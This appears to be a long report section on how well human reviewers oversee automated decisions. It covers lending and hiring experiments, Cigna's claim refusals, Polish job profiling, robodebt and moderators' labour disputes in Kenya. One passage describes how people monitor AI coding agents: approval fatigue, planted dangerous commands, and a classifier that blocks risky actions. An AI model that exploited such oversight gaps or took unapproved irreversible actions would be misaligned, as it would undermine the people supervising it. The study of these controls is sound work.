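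*Explanations* have a mixed record. Both AI groups in the European experiment saw them, so it didn't test whether they help. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2024) had people guess occupations from short biographies with the help of an AI that highlighted the words behind its answer. People overrode more of its stereotyped answers when it highlighted words that revealed gender and had nothing to do with the job, but accepted more stereotyped mistakes when the highlighted words looked relevant. Neither display helped them tell correct answers from wrong ones, so the gain in fairness came with overrides of correct answers. A biased credit model that relies on plausible-looking reasons would be particularly hard to catch through explanations.

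Evidence on the other remedies is mostly older and about accuracy or safety. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice on replacing ingredients in a meal. One was to have them decide before seeing the AI's answer. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Deciding first also does not correct a reviewer's own bias. On one recruiting platform, lists were fairest when recruiters looked at the AI's suggestions before doing their own search, so the best order may depend on whether the reviewer or the AI is more biased.

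In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants in a simulated flight task made fewer automation bias errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The interviews in Italy and Germany suggest that a loan officer who answers to someone interested only in repayments will become more careful about repayments. If the lender wants accountability to make decisions fairer, the officer's supervisor also has to ask about wrongly refused applicants.

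*Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), a related experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, tested the effects of training and of adding a second person. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the machine, but they missed just as many problems when the machine gave no warning. Crews of two did no better than people working alone. This is a bad sign for the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match, though the Act requires them to confirm it separately and the crews worked together.

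Suppose the invented lender has two officers read each refusal separately, and either can overturn it. Each catches 40% of the wrong refusals and overturns 2% of the correct ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the wrong refusals, but they also overturn almost 4% of the correct ones and take twice as long. If they tend to miss the same wrong refusals, the second officer adds much less. The German reviewers' shared preference for Germans shows how easily this could happen, so the lender should at least avoid pairing officers who tend to make the same mistakes.

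*Planted errors* can help reviewers catch more errors as well as measure how many they catch, because people often overlook what they rarely see. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the images, but 30% of those that appeared in one image in a hundred. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) later reduced such misses in a simulated baggage check by giving people short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback. The practice made people more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from other items, so a credit officer who trained this way would probably also override correct decisions more often.

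None of these results justifies relying on one remedy. Correcting the model has the best support for improving fairness, and it is the only remedy here that does not depend on the reviewer noticing anything. But it did not remove the reviewers' own bias about nationality, so the lender would still have to compare final decisions between groups.

### A few minutes of work, and a few euros

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence of cause and effect, but the reviewers faced low stakes and little pressure. A European applicant whom nobody hired missed out on a €4.30 wage. The reviewers earned an average of about €6 for hiring and €4.40 for lending, made 12 choices, and never met the people they turned down. Nobody could appeal, and no manager complained about delays.

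It is hard to say in which direction this distorts the results. Someone deciding whether a family gets a mortgage may read more carefully than someone earning points in an experiment. She may also be tired, have a backlog of files, and know that her manager dislikes overrides. With experience, she might have learned where the model goes wrong, or stopped checking because it is usually right. Workshop participants expected to trust an AI more after seeing it succeed, but an experiment without feedback cannot test this.

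A company can, however, run an experiment on its own reviewers. The lender's software could randomly choose, for each file, whether an officer sees the model's recommendation immediately or only after recording her own view. The lender already plants 20 wrong refusals of group B applicants a week, and its officers catch only about 20% of them. If deciding first raised that rate to 35%, the lender would need about 140 planted errors under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At 20 a week, split between the two arrangements, that would take 14 weeks. The lender should also plant correct refusals, to find out how many more bad loans officers approve when they decide first.

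## Records from deployed systems

Software that supports real decisions usually records who opened a file, what they clicked and what happened next. These logs cover thousands of decisions by people doing their normal jobs, which an experiment rarely can. But nobody assigned the reviewers to different systems at random, so it is harder to tell what caused a result. Some of the best evidence also comes from journalists and auditors who examined systems that their owners had published little about.

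### Recruiters who improved on the AI

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 27 months of logs from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, Jobindex recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact. Since 2023, the software has first shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates. They can check the list or skip it, and can search by hand either way.

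Between April 2023 and July 2025, recruiters checked the list for 37,070 vacancies and skipped it for 21,695. They contacted about 1.35 million candidates in all. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters. The researchers inferred gender from first names where candidates had not stated it, and the trends were the same when they used only candidates who had stated their gender.

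Their measure is the conditional demographic parity (CDP) ratio. It compares how often women and men are selected from the same pool, Q:

CDP = P(selected | woman, in Q) / P(selected | man, in Q)

If the pool contains 10,000 women and 10,000 men, and recruiters contact 800 of the women and 1,000 of the men, the ratio is 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a lower one means women are under-represented.

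| Who chose the candidates | Average CDP ratio |
|---|---|
| AI, all 100 recommendations | 0.642 |
| AI, top of the list only | 0.699 |
| Recruiters, from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| Recruiters searching by hand after skipping the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters searching by hand after checking the list | 0.876 |
| Recruiters who checked the list, all their choices together | 0.854 |

"Top of the list" means as many candidates as the recruiter contacted, so 0.699 is roughly the ratio Jobindex would get if the software contacted people by itself. For the vacancies where recruiters checked the list, the ratio at the top of the list was 0.710, and review raised it to 0.791. With equal numbers of women and men in the pool, that means 79 women for every 100 men instead of 71.

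There is weaker evidence that looking at the AI's list makes later searches fairer. Recruiters chose which lists to check, partly based on the vacancy's industry and how difficult it seemed, so the vacancies where they checked the list may differ from those where they didn't. The paper also reports an advantage of 0.063 for the combined process over searching by hand, but the averages of 0.854 and 0.813 differ by only 0.041.

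The pool for these averages was every CV available that month, regardless of occupation, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower the ratio even if recruiters treated women and men alike. Kaya and Bogers therefore also compared candidates within 87 job categories and found that women were under-represented in about 85% of them. The ratio was 0.49 in iron and metal work and 0.73 in childcare, where most of the CVs belong to women, but 1.39 in executive management.

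### Why review helped at Jobindex

Participants in the University of Washington's experiment mostly copied a biased shortlist, but they had only five candidates to choose from. A Jobindex recruiter contacts about 23 people per vacancy and can look far beyond the AI's list, so disagreeing with it is easy.

Hiding gender probably helped as well. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the AI learned its bias from decisions made when recruiters could still see names and photos. If so, today's recruiters are correcting a bias that the AI learned from earlier recruiters. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, reviewers could see gender and nationality in the file.

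The ratio also rose as recruiters looked more closely. Among candidates on the AI's list, it was 0.650 for those whose summary a recruiter saw, 0.743 for those whose CV the recruiter opened, and 0.791 for those the recruiter contacted. Differences between individual recruiters explained only 2.7% of the variation, so the rise was not due to a few unusually fair recruiters.

This doesn't prove that recruiters were trying to be fair. They may only have been removing unsuitable candidates, more of whom were men than women. The effect on applicants is the same, but a recruiter who checks only for suitability would miss a biased recommendation that looks suitable.

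About 15% of the candidates contacted replied positively, and this rate was almost unrelated to the ratio (a correlation of 0.067). Jobindex therefore could not have found the gap by monitoring candidates' responses. The result is also good for the company, because fairer lists did not get fewer positive replies.

### A signature every 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, uses software called PXDX to pick out claims to refuse, and its doctors sign the refusals. PXDX compares each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay, without machine learning. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

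In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening patients' files. Every month, Cigna sent its doctors a spreadsheet showing how many cases each had handled.

One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. The patient, himself a doctor, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although documenting one would normally have required a test. An independent reviewer finally read the medical record and overruled Cigna, seven months after the test.

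Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happen after treatment and so do not deny anyone care. The company did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. The Hospitalist reported that two members later sued Cigna in California, alleging that it failed to review claims in a "thorough, fair, and objective" way, and that Cigna replied that it uses technology to verify coding.

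Appeals reveal little about such a system. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX refusal. In its Medicare Advantage plans, which cover mostly older Americans, patients appealed about a fifth of refusals to authorize treatment in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to a congressional letter that ProPublica described. If PXDX appeals succeeded equally often, 300,000 refusals would lead to 15,000 appeals and 12,000 reversals. Cigna could then report that 96% of these refusals stood, although nobody had re-examined 285,000 of them. The 80% success rate might not apply to those, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Across American insurers, customers appealed only about 0.2% of more than 49 million refusals in 2021, PBS reported.

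### One override in a hundred

Poland introduced a scoring system in 2014 to decide what help unemployed people could get. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that the system used 24 pieces of information, including age, gender, disability and interview answers, to put each person into one of three profiles. About two thirds went into the second profile, which received the most resources. About 30% went into the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness, and job centres offered them little in practice.

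The Ministry of Labour intended the score as advice, and clerks could reject it. According to early statistics, they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Overrides were rare mainly because clerks lacked the time to consider the decision, but also because they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody questioned it later. The ministry also wanted job centres to make decisions in a more standard way, which conflicted with letting clerks override the score.

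The people who used this system did not think it was good, so quality is an unlikely explanation for how few overrides it produced. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted it changed. The national audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Its scoring rules treated women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the third profile. They had no right to challenge the computer's decision or to have a person reconsider it.

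The override rate also missed some of the clerks' influence. They had to translate what a person said into fixed answers, for example by choosing one of 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, a study of the same system, describes how much discretion this required, with no legal rules to guide it. A clerk who wanted someone to get more help could record a different answer instead of overriding the result. This might protect that person, but it would also make people's treatment depend on which clerk they saw.

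The government defended profiling as a way to tailor support and get better value for money. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the system used. This ruling did not establish that the clerks' review was inadequate. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

### What robodebt's investigators had been doing

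Cigna and the Polish job centres kept a person in the process, but Australia's robodebt program removed the investigators who used to check mismatches between benefit and tax records before the government asked anyone for money. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the automated program was neither fair nor legal.

The investigators had caught errors and kept the burden of proof on the government. They could also open only so many files, which limited the number of people a bad method could harm. Without them, the government could send a demand for every mismatch at almost no extra cost.

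The 470,000 wrongful debts averaged about A$1,500. Like Cigna's refusals of a few hundred dollars, many were probably small enough that people paid instead of arguing. A government that treated payment as proof of a debt would have counted the debts these people paid as correct.

### How often people stop an AI agent

AI agents can produce detailed records because the software can log every request for approval. Anthropic has published such data for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked the user for approval before each action unless the user turned this off.

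According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is a shift from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop review.

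More interruptions do not necessarily mean more protection. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

Anthropic also examined about a million individual actions by agents its customers built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, and the model sometimes marked a person as involved when none was, so the true rates of human involvement are probably lower.

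Other records come from public software projects, where people review agent-written code before it becomes part of the product. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so the change was not a general increase in leniency.

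Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were probably getting used to the agents and looking less carefully. They acknowledge that the agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals. They treat the fall in comments as evidence against this explanation, but better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found in the same data that reviewers' writing style also drifted in ways that standard text measures missed. Counting the faults that reviewers let through would settle the question, but neither study could do this.

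### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is when people get so many approval requests, nearly all of them harmless, that they stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to act. Most of these requests probably deserve approval, so this figure alone does not show fatigue.

A test with planted errors is better evidence. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and each saw one clearly dangerous command among the normal requests. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

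Anthropic used these results to justify "auto mode", in which software checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The software blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It missed only 6 of the 143 commands that people caught, so on this test, adding a person clicking through requests would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic's results warrant caution because it sells the product and benefits if people let it run for longer. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing from a mistake. The 89% is also hard to judge because Anthropic does not report what share of harmless commands auto mode blocked.

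People pay more attention when they get fewer, more important questions. Claude Code can show its whole plan before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans. Many may prefer another approach, but they have evidently read the plan. Users of Anthropic's Claude apps can also set different rules for different actions, such as letting the agent read a calendar without asking but requiring approval before it sends an invitation.

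Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 8 of them irreversible. Reviewing every action for ten seconds would take nearly three hours, and the reviewer would probably stop reading long before the end. Reviewing only the 8 irreversible actions, for two minutes each, would take 16 minutes and be a much better use of the reviewer's attention, provided the software identifies them correctly.

Irreversibility is too narrow a test for some values, however. An agent that opens a patient's medical record changes nothing in the file, but the patient still loses some privacy. An organization should therefore decide which actions need approval based on the values it wants to protect, as well as on whether someone can undo them.

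In auto mode, software now decides whether most actions go ahead, which is a bigger change than asking people for approval less often. The mode returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, and in October announced the same for most of its Claude apps. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) also look beyond approvals, naming after-the-fact auditing, real-time monitoring and steering as the key ways to oversee agents.

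### The number that looked fine

In each of these cases, somebody could have pointed to a number that looked acceptable.

| Case | Value at stake | What looked acceptable | What would have shown the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobindex's AI list | Fairness between women and men | Candidates' positive replies | Selection rates for women and men, before and after review |
| Cigna | Accountability for a medical judgement | Claims cleared and money saved | The share of refusals for which a doctor opened the file |
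| Polish profiling | Equal treatment and contestability | Clerks' agreement with 99% of scores | Profiles compared by gender, disability and place, and clerks' own choices before they saw the score |
| Robodebt | Dignity and a fair hearing | The number of debts found | The share of a random sample of debts that payslips confirmed |
| Code written by agents | Safety | Rising approval | Faults found later in approved code |
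| Claude Code's requests | Safety | 97% approval and more finished work | The catch rate for planted dangerous commands |

Most of the measures in the last column, like those on the hypothetical lender's scorecard, need only a sample or a comparison of existing records. Cigna, for example, could have counted opened files without re-examining any claims.

### Clicks without reasons

Logs record what people clicked but not their reasons. The Jobindex data don't show whether a recruiter wanted a balanced list or only wanted qualified people. In the code review data, the median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could be because reviewers read more slowly or, more probably, because the queue grew longer. Even the reasons for interruptions in Anthropic's data are a model's interpretation of what users did and wrote.

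An organization can ask reviewers to write down their reasons, but a reviewer who fears her supervisor may not write "I had no time to read this". She is more likely to say so in an interview with an outsider.

The failures in this section are not a random sample either. Cigna's practice became public because former employees talked and internal documents reached journalists. A digital rights group had to go to court to get details of the Polish system. Few journalists would investigate an insurer whose doctors read every file, so these cases show how review becomes nominal but not how often it does. The more favourable results may be unrepresentative too. Jobindex and Anthropic both gave their own researchers access to the data, and a company with worse results could have kept them private.

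Routine audits avoid some of this problem. Poland's audit office examined profiling as part of a general review of the employment service, so its inquiry did not depend on a leak. If audit offices did the same at randomly selected public bodies each year, they could begin to estimate how common nominal review is in government. A similar estimate for private companies would require a regulator with the power to inspect companies that nobody has complained about.

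## Interviews and court cases on reviewers' working conditions

Reviewers' own accounts raise the question of what an organization owes them. Reviewers include data labellers, content moderators, and staff who approve an AI's decisions, such as credit officers.

### Two reasons to protect reviewers

Reviewers' working conditions matter partly because reviewers' welfare matters in itself. A moderator who develops post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) has been harmed even if all her decisions were right. Tired, frightened or underpaid reviewers may also protect other people less well.

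Both reasons usually support the same measures, but not always. Suppose a platform finds that moderators catch fewer violent videos after six months in the job. Replacing them all twice a year would keep the catch rate high but expose many more people to the videos. A framework that justifies breaks and counselling only as ways to improve decisions gives no reason to reject that policy.

The second reason is also less certain than it sounds, at least for pay. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that online workers did more tasks when they were paid more, but did not do them more accurately. Better pay may still persuade experienced reviewers to stay, which a short experiment cannot detect. But a lender that raised pay only to improve accuracy might see no improvement and lower pay again.

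### What reviewers describe

For *Digital Labour Platforms and the Future of Work* (2018), the International Labour Organization surveyed 3,500 people in 75 countries who did short online tasks, including labelling and moderation. They earned an average of $4.43 per paid hour. For every paid hour, they also spent about 20 minutes on unpaid work such as looking for tasks, which lowered their average to about $3.30 per hour worked.

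Workers and employers often disagree about basic facts. In 2023 Billy Perrigo of TIME interviewed four people who had worked in Kenya for the outsourcing company Sama, labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognize such text. Perrigo reported take-home pay of about $1.32 to $2 an hour and a workload of 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama put the pay at $1.46 to $3.74 after tax and the workload at 70 passages. A labeller would have about two minutes per passage at 250 and nearly eight at 70, and only the shift records could settle which workload figure is right.

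Targets can also discourage reviewers from using their own judgement. For *The Trauma Floor* (2019), Casey Newton of The Verge interviewed a dozen current and former employees of a Facebook contractor in Phoenix, Arizona. Moderators there had a target of 95% accuracy, and a decision counted as accurate if an auditor agreed with it. A moderator who went against a rule she thought was unfair would therefore have lowered her score. Staff also got nine minutes of "wellness time" a day to recover from what they had seen.

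The best survey evidence on moderators' mental health comes from *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024), for which Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed 213 moderators. More than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw disturbing material more often tended to be more distressed, but less so if they had supportive colleagues. The moderators were surveyed only once, so it is not known how they felt before they started the job, but the link with exposure suggests that the work contributed to their distress.

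The Guardian reported in December 2024 that a Kenyan psychiatrist, Ian Kanyanya, had assessed 144 of the 185 former Facebook moderators who were suing Meta, Facebook's owner. He diagnosed PTSD in all 144 and found severe or extremely severe symptoms in 81% of them, or about 117 people. Even if none of the other 41 claimants had severe symptoms, that would be 63% of the whole group. But people who sue over harm to their health are more likely than their colleagues to be ill, and they have money at stake, so these figures do not give the rates among moderators in general.

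Interviews have similar problems because journalists look for people with something to report, while non-disclosure agreements keep others quiet. The accounts could therefore overstate or understate how common the reported conditions are. Twelve consistent interviews are good evidence of how one site worked and how it felt to work there. To estimate how common such conditions are, a researcher would need a random sample from the staff lists of many contractors, and outsiders do not have those lists.

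### The Kenyan cases

In 2019, Daniel Motaung, a South African, took a job in Nairobi with Sama, which was moderating Facebook posts for Meta. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit*, his lawyers claim that Sama's advertisements used terms such as "call centre agents" and did not warn applicants about disturbing content. He was later diagnosed with PTSD and severe depression. Sama fired him soon after he tried to form a union.

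In May 2022 he sued Meta and Sama, alleging forced labour, human trafficking and union busting. Among other things, he wants outsourced moderators to have the same health care and pay scale as Meta's own employees. Sama calls the allegations inaccurate and says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Meta mainly argues that it never employed him. His lawyers reply that Sama's staff used Facebook's internal systems and that Meta's software tracked their screen time.

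In early 2023 Sama stopped moderating for Meta, and more than 200 people lost their jobs. DW's *Kenya* reports that Sama gave economic reasons, while the moderators believe they lost their jobs for complaining and trying to organize. They also say that Majorel, Meta's next contractor, would not consider them. In March 2023 a group of them brought a second case, which has since grown to about 185 people.

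Some of these moderators said they watched horrific content for eight hours a day and earned 60,000 shillings ($414) a month, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya appellate court rules that Meta can be sued in Kenya*. Over 22 working days, that is about $2.35 an hour. Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports that Sama has said it offered four times the local minimum wage and unlimited mental health support. The two statements about pay could both be true. The moderators say they did not have enough access to counselling, and an unlimited offer does little to help someone whose targets leave no time for an appointment.

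Meta says it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard and provide trained practitioners on site. In a statement quoted in openDemocracy's *Facebook lawsuit in Kenya could affect Big Tech accountability across Africa*, the company added that it encourages reviewers to raise issues and regularly has independent auditors check its contractors. Publishing those audits would help settle the dispute.

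The courts have so far dealt mainly with whether Meta can be sued in Kenya. In *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, Nothias describes how a labour court judge provisionally treated Meta as the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used its software. In June 2023 the court halted the redundancies and ordered that the moderators continue to be paid and that Meta provide them with medical and psychological care. Settlement talks failed that autumn. In December a judge found that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" broken the order to pay wages, according to Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023).

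The Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that both cases could proceed against Meta. However, it did not uphold the order to suspend the dismissals and keep paying salaries, according to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*. The moderators therefore had to wait for a trial without that income.

In April 2026 the labour court ordered witnesses for Meta and Sama to appear for cross-examination, including a Meta director whose written evidence the moderators call misleading. According to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026), it also refused to dismiss Motaung's amended claim. The group's case was back in court on 19 October 2026. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) notes that the allegations are not yet established findings. More than four years after Motaung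 sued, the rulings therefore establish that Meta has to answer the claims, but not that the claims are true. (Another 30 former moderators are suing for Sh3.6 billion, according to Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.)

In August 2026 Kenya's parliament approved amendments that would make an outsourcing company answer its workers' claims even if another company benefits from their work. Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) concludes that this in effect frees Meta and other clients from liability. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), the majority leader, Kimani Ichung'wah, presented the bill as a way to recognize remote and outsourced workers as employees. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a moderator would have a clear employer to sue, but that employer might have no money left once its main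 client had gone. Radio Generation's *High Court rules Business Laws (Amendment) Bill challenge is premature* reports that the court dismissed a challenge to the bill by a group called The Oversight Lab and 35 other petitioners. The bill still needs the president's assent.

Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that in November 2026 The Oversight Lab called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

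### What a fair contract would contain

The Partnership on AI, which Facebook helped to found, has published guidance for companies that buy "data enrichment", its term for labelling, rating and similar work. Its paper *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services* (2021) argues that the buyer's choices about deadlines, payment and instructions largely determine working conditions, even when a contractor employs the workers.

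The AI laboratory DeepMind, part of Google's parent company, worked with the Partnership to put this into practice, and they published an account in 2022. DeepMind's research teams are to follow five steps:

1. Choose a suitable payment model and pay every worker at least the local living wage.
2. Run a pilot before the full project.
3. Find workers who are suited to the task.
4. Give them instructions that someone has tested.
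5. Set up clear and regular ways for them to communicate with the team.

The pilot is a check on pay as well as quality. A team that pays $0.50 per item and expects 20 items an hour is planning to pay $10 an hour. If careful workers finish only 12 items an hour in the pilot, they will earn $6, and the team has to raise the rate before it hires anyone else.

A living wage is also a better pay floor than the ones Meta and Sama cite, because it is based on what a household needs in a particular place. An industry standard can be low everywhere, and four times a very low minimum wage may still not cover the rent.

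None of the five steps limits exposure to disturbing material. A 2020 US settlement went further: Facebook agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $52 million to current and former moderators and to give moderators tools that mute sound and show videos in black and white by default. Such tools need not make decisions worse. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020), Das, Dang and Lease found that people who saw blurred images and could uncover parts of them had less emotional exposure and remained accurate.

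Outsiders can check some of these terms much more easily than others.

| Term | What an outsider can check | What requires access to workers or records |
|---|---|---|
| Pay floor | A published hourly rate against a local living wage estimate | Unpaid hours, deductions and missed bonuses |
| Clear instructions | The instructions, if the company publishes them | Whether workers had time to read them |
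| Channel for complaints | Whether one exists and who runs it | Whether people who use it keep their jobs |
| Limits on exposure | A written maximum number of hours | What people saw, and for how long |

DeepMind's account describes a process and was written with the company's help, so it doesn't show what workers received. Independent ratings are more useful. Fairwork, a research project that rates employers on pay, union rights and other conditions, gave Sama 3 out of 10, according to PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya*. Most companies publish too little for anyone to check. Eco-Business' *Asia demonstrates least transparency on AI safeguards for workers* reports that only 7% of 1,279 Asian companies disclose any safeguards for workers against AI risks.

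### Refusing, escalating and stopping

A partner at the consultancy KPMG in India argues in Business Today that reviewers need clear authority to pause, challenge or escalate. This authority has little effect if reviewers, like the Polish job centre clerks, fear trouble for using it.

Contract workers also face the risk that the client will end the whole contract. In February 2026 Swedish media published interviews with Sama workers who had seen people undressing in videos they labelled from Meta's smart glasses. In April Sama announced 1,108 layoffs after Meta ended a major contract. One worker told PressAfrik that a story was going round the office that the people who had talked to the press were to blame, and that anyone who raised a problem could quickly become a target. This account doesn't prove that the interviews caused Meta's decision. But reviewers who believe they did may keep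 quiet to protect their colleagues' jobs, even if they are willing to risk their own.

A contractor's promise not to punish workers who object therefore covers only part of the risk. The client would also have to promise not to end or shrink a contract because workers raised concerns, and give workers a way to contact it directly.

The EU AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. A credit officer who reports that her lender gives reviewers no training could rely on this protection once the duty to train them applies. But an officer who only overrides 40 refusals in a week is not reporting a breach, and her manager could still give her a poor appraisal for being slow.

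The lender can check its own records for this kind of penalty. It could take officers who do equally well on planted files, which include both wrong and correct refusals, and compare the pay rises of frequent overriders with those of the rest. If the frequent overriders get smaller rises year after year, they are probably being penalized for their objections, regardless of the lender's policy. The lender should also let an officer stop the refusal letters first and justify it afterwards, with someone outside the sales department judging whether she acted in good faith.

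### Where future reviewers will come from

Fern Halper worries that call centres are automating the work that trains junior staff, and the KPMG partner says the same concern applies to credit analysts and claims specialists. He offers no data, but research on surgeons shows how such training can disappear. In *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matthew Beane found that a senior surgeon needs a trainee's help in a conventional operation but can do most of a robotic one alone. Trainees mostly watched the robotic operations, and only a minority became competent, often by practising in ways their hospitals did not officially approve.

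Experienced people may lose skills too. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop is a reason for concern, but the researchers did not assign the AI at random and the patients may have differed, so the study does not establish how much skill the doctors lost.

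The KPMG partner suggests giving juniors periods of hands-on work, having them review cases alongside the AI, and letting them practise on files with planted errors. At the invented lender, a trainee who decides 150 files a week without seeing the model's score, at 12 minutes each, would spend 30 hours on them. An experienced officer who spends five minutes discussing each of the 40 hardest files would need another three hours or so. The lender would be paying for almost a full post that adds nothing to this year's output, and a finance director could easily cut it. The damage would appear only years later, when the last officers who had learned to judge applications without the model retired.
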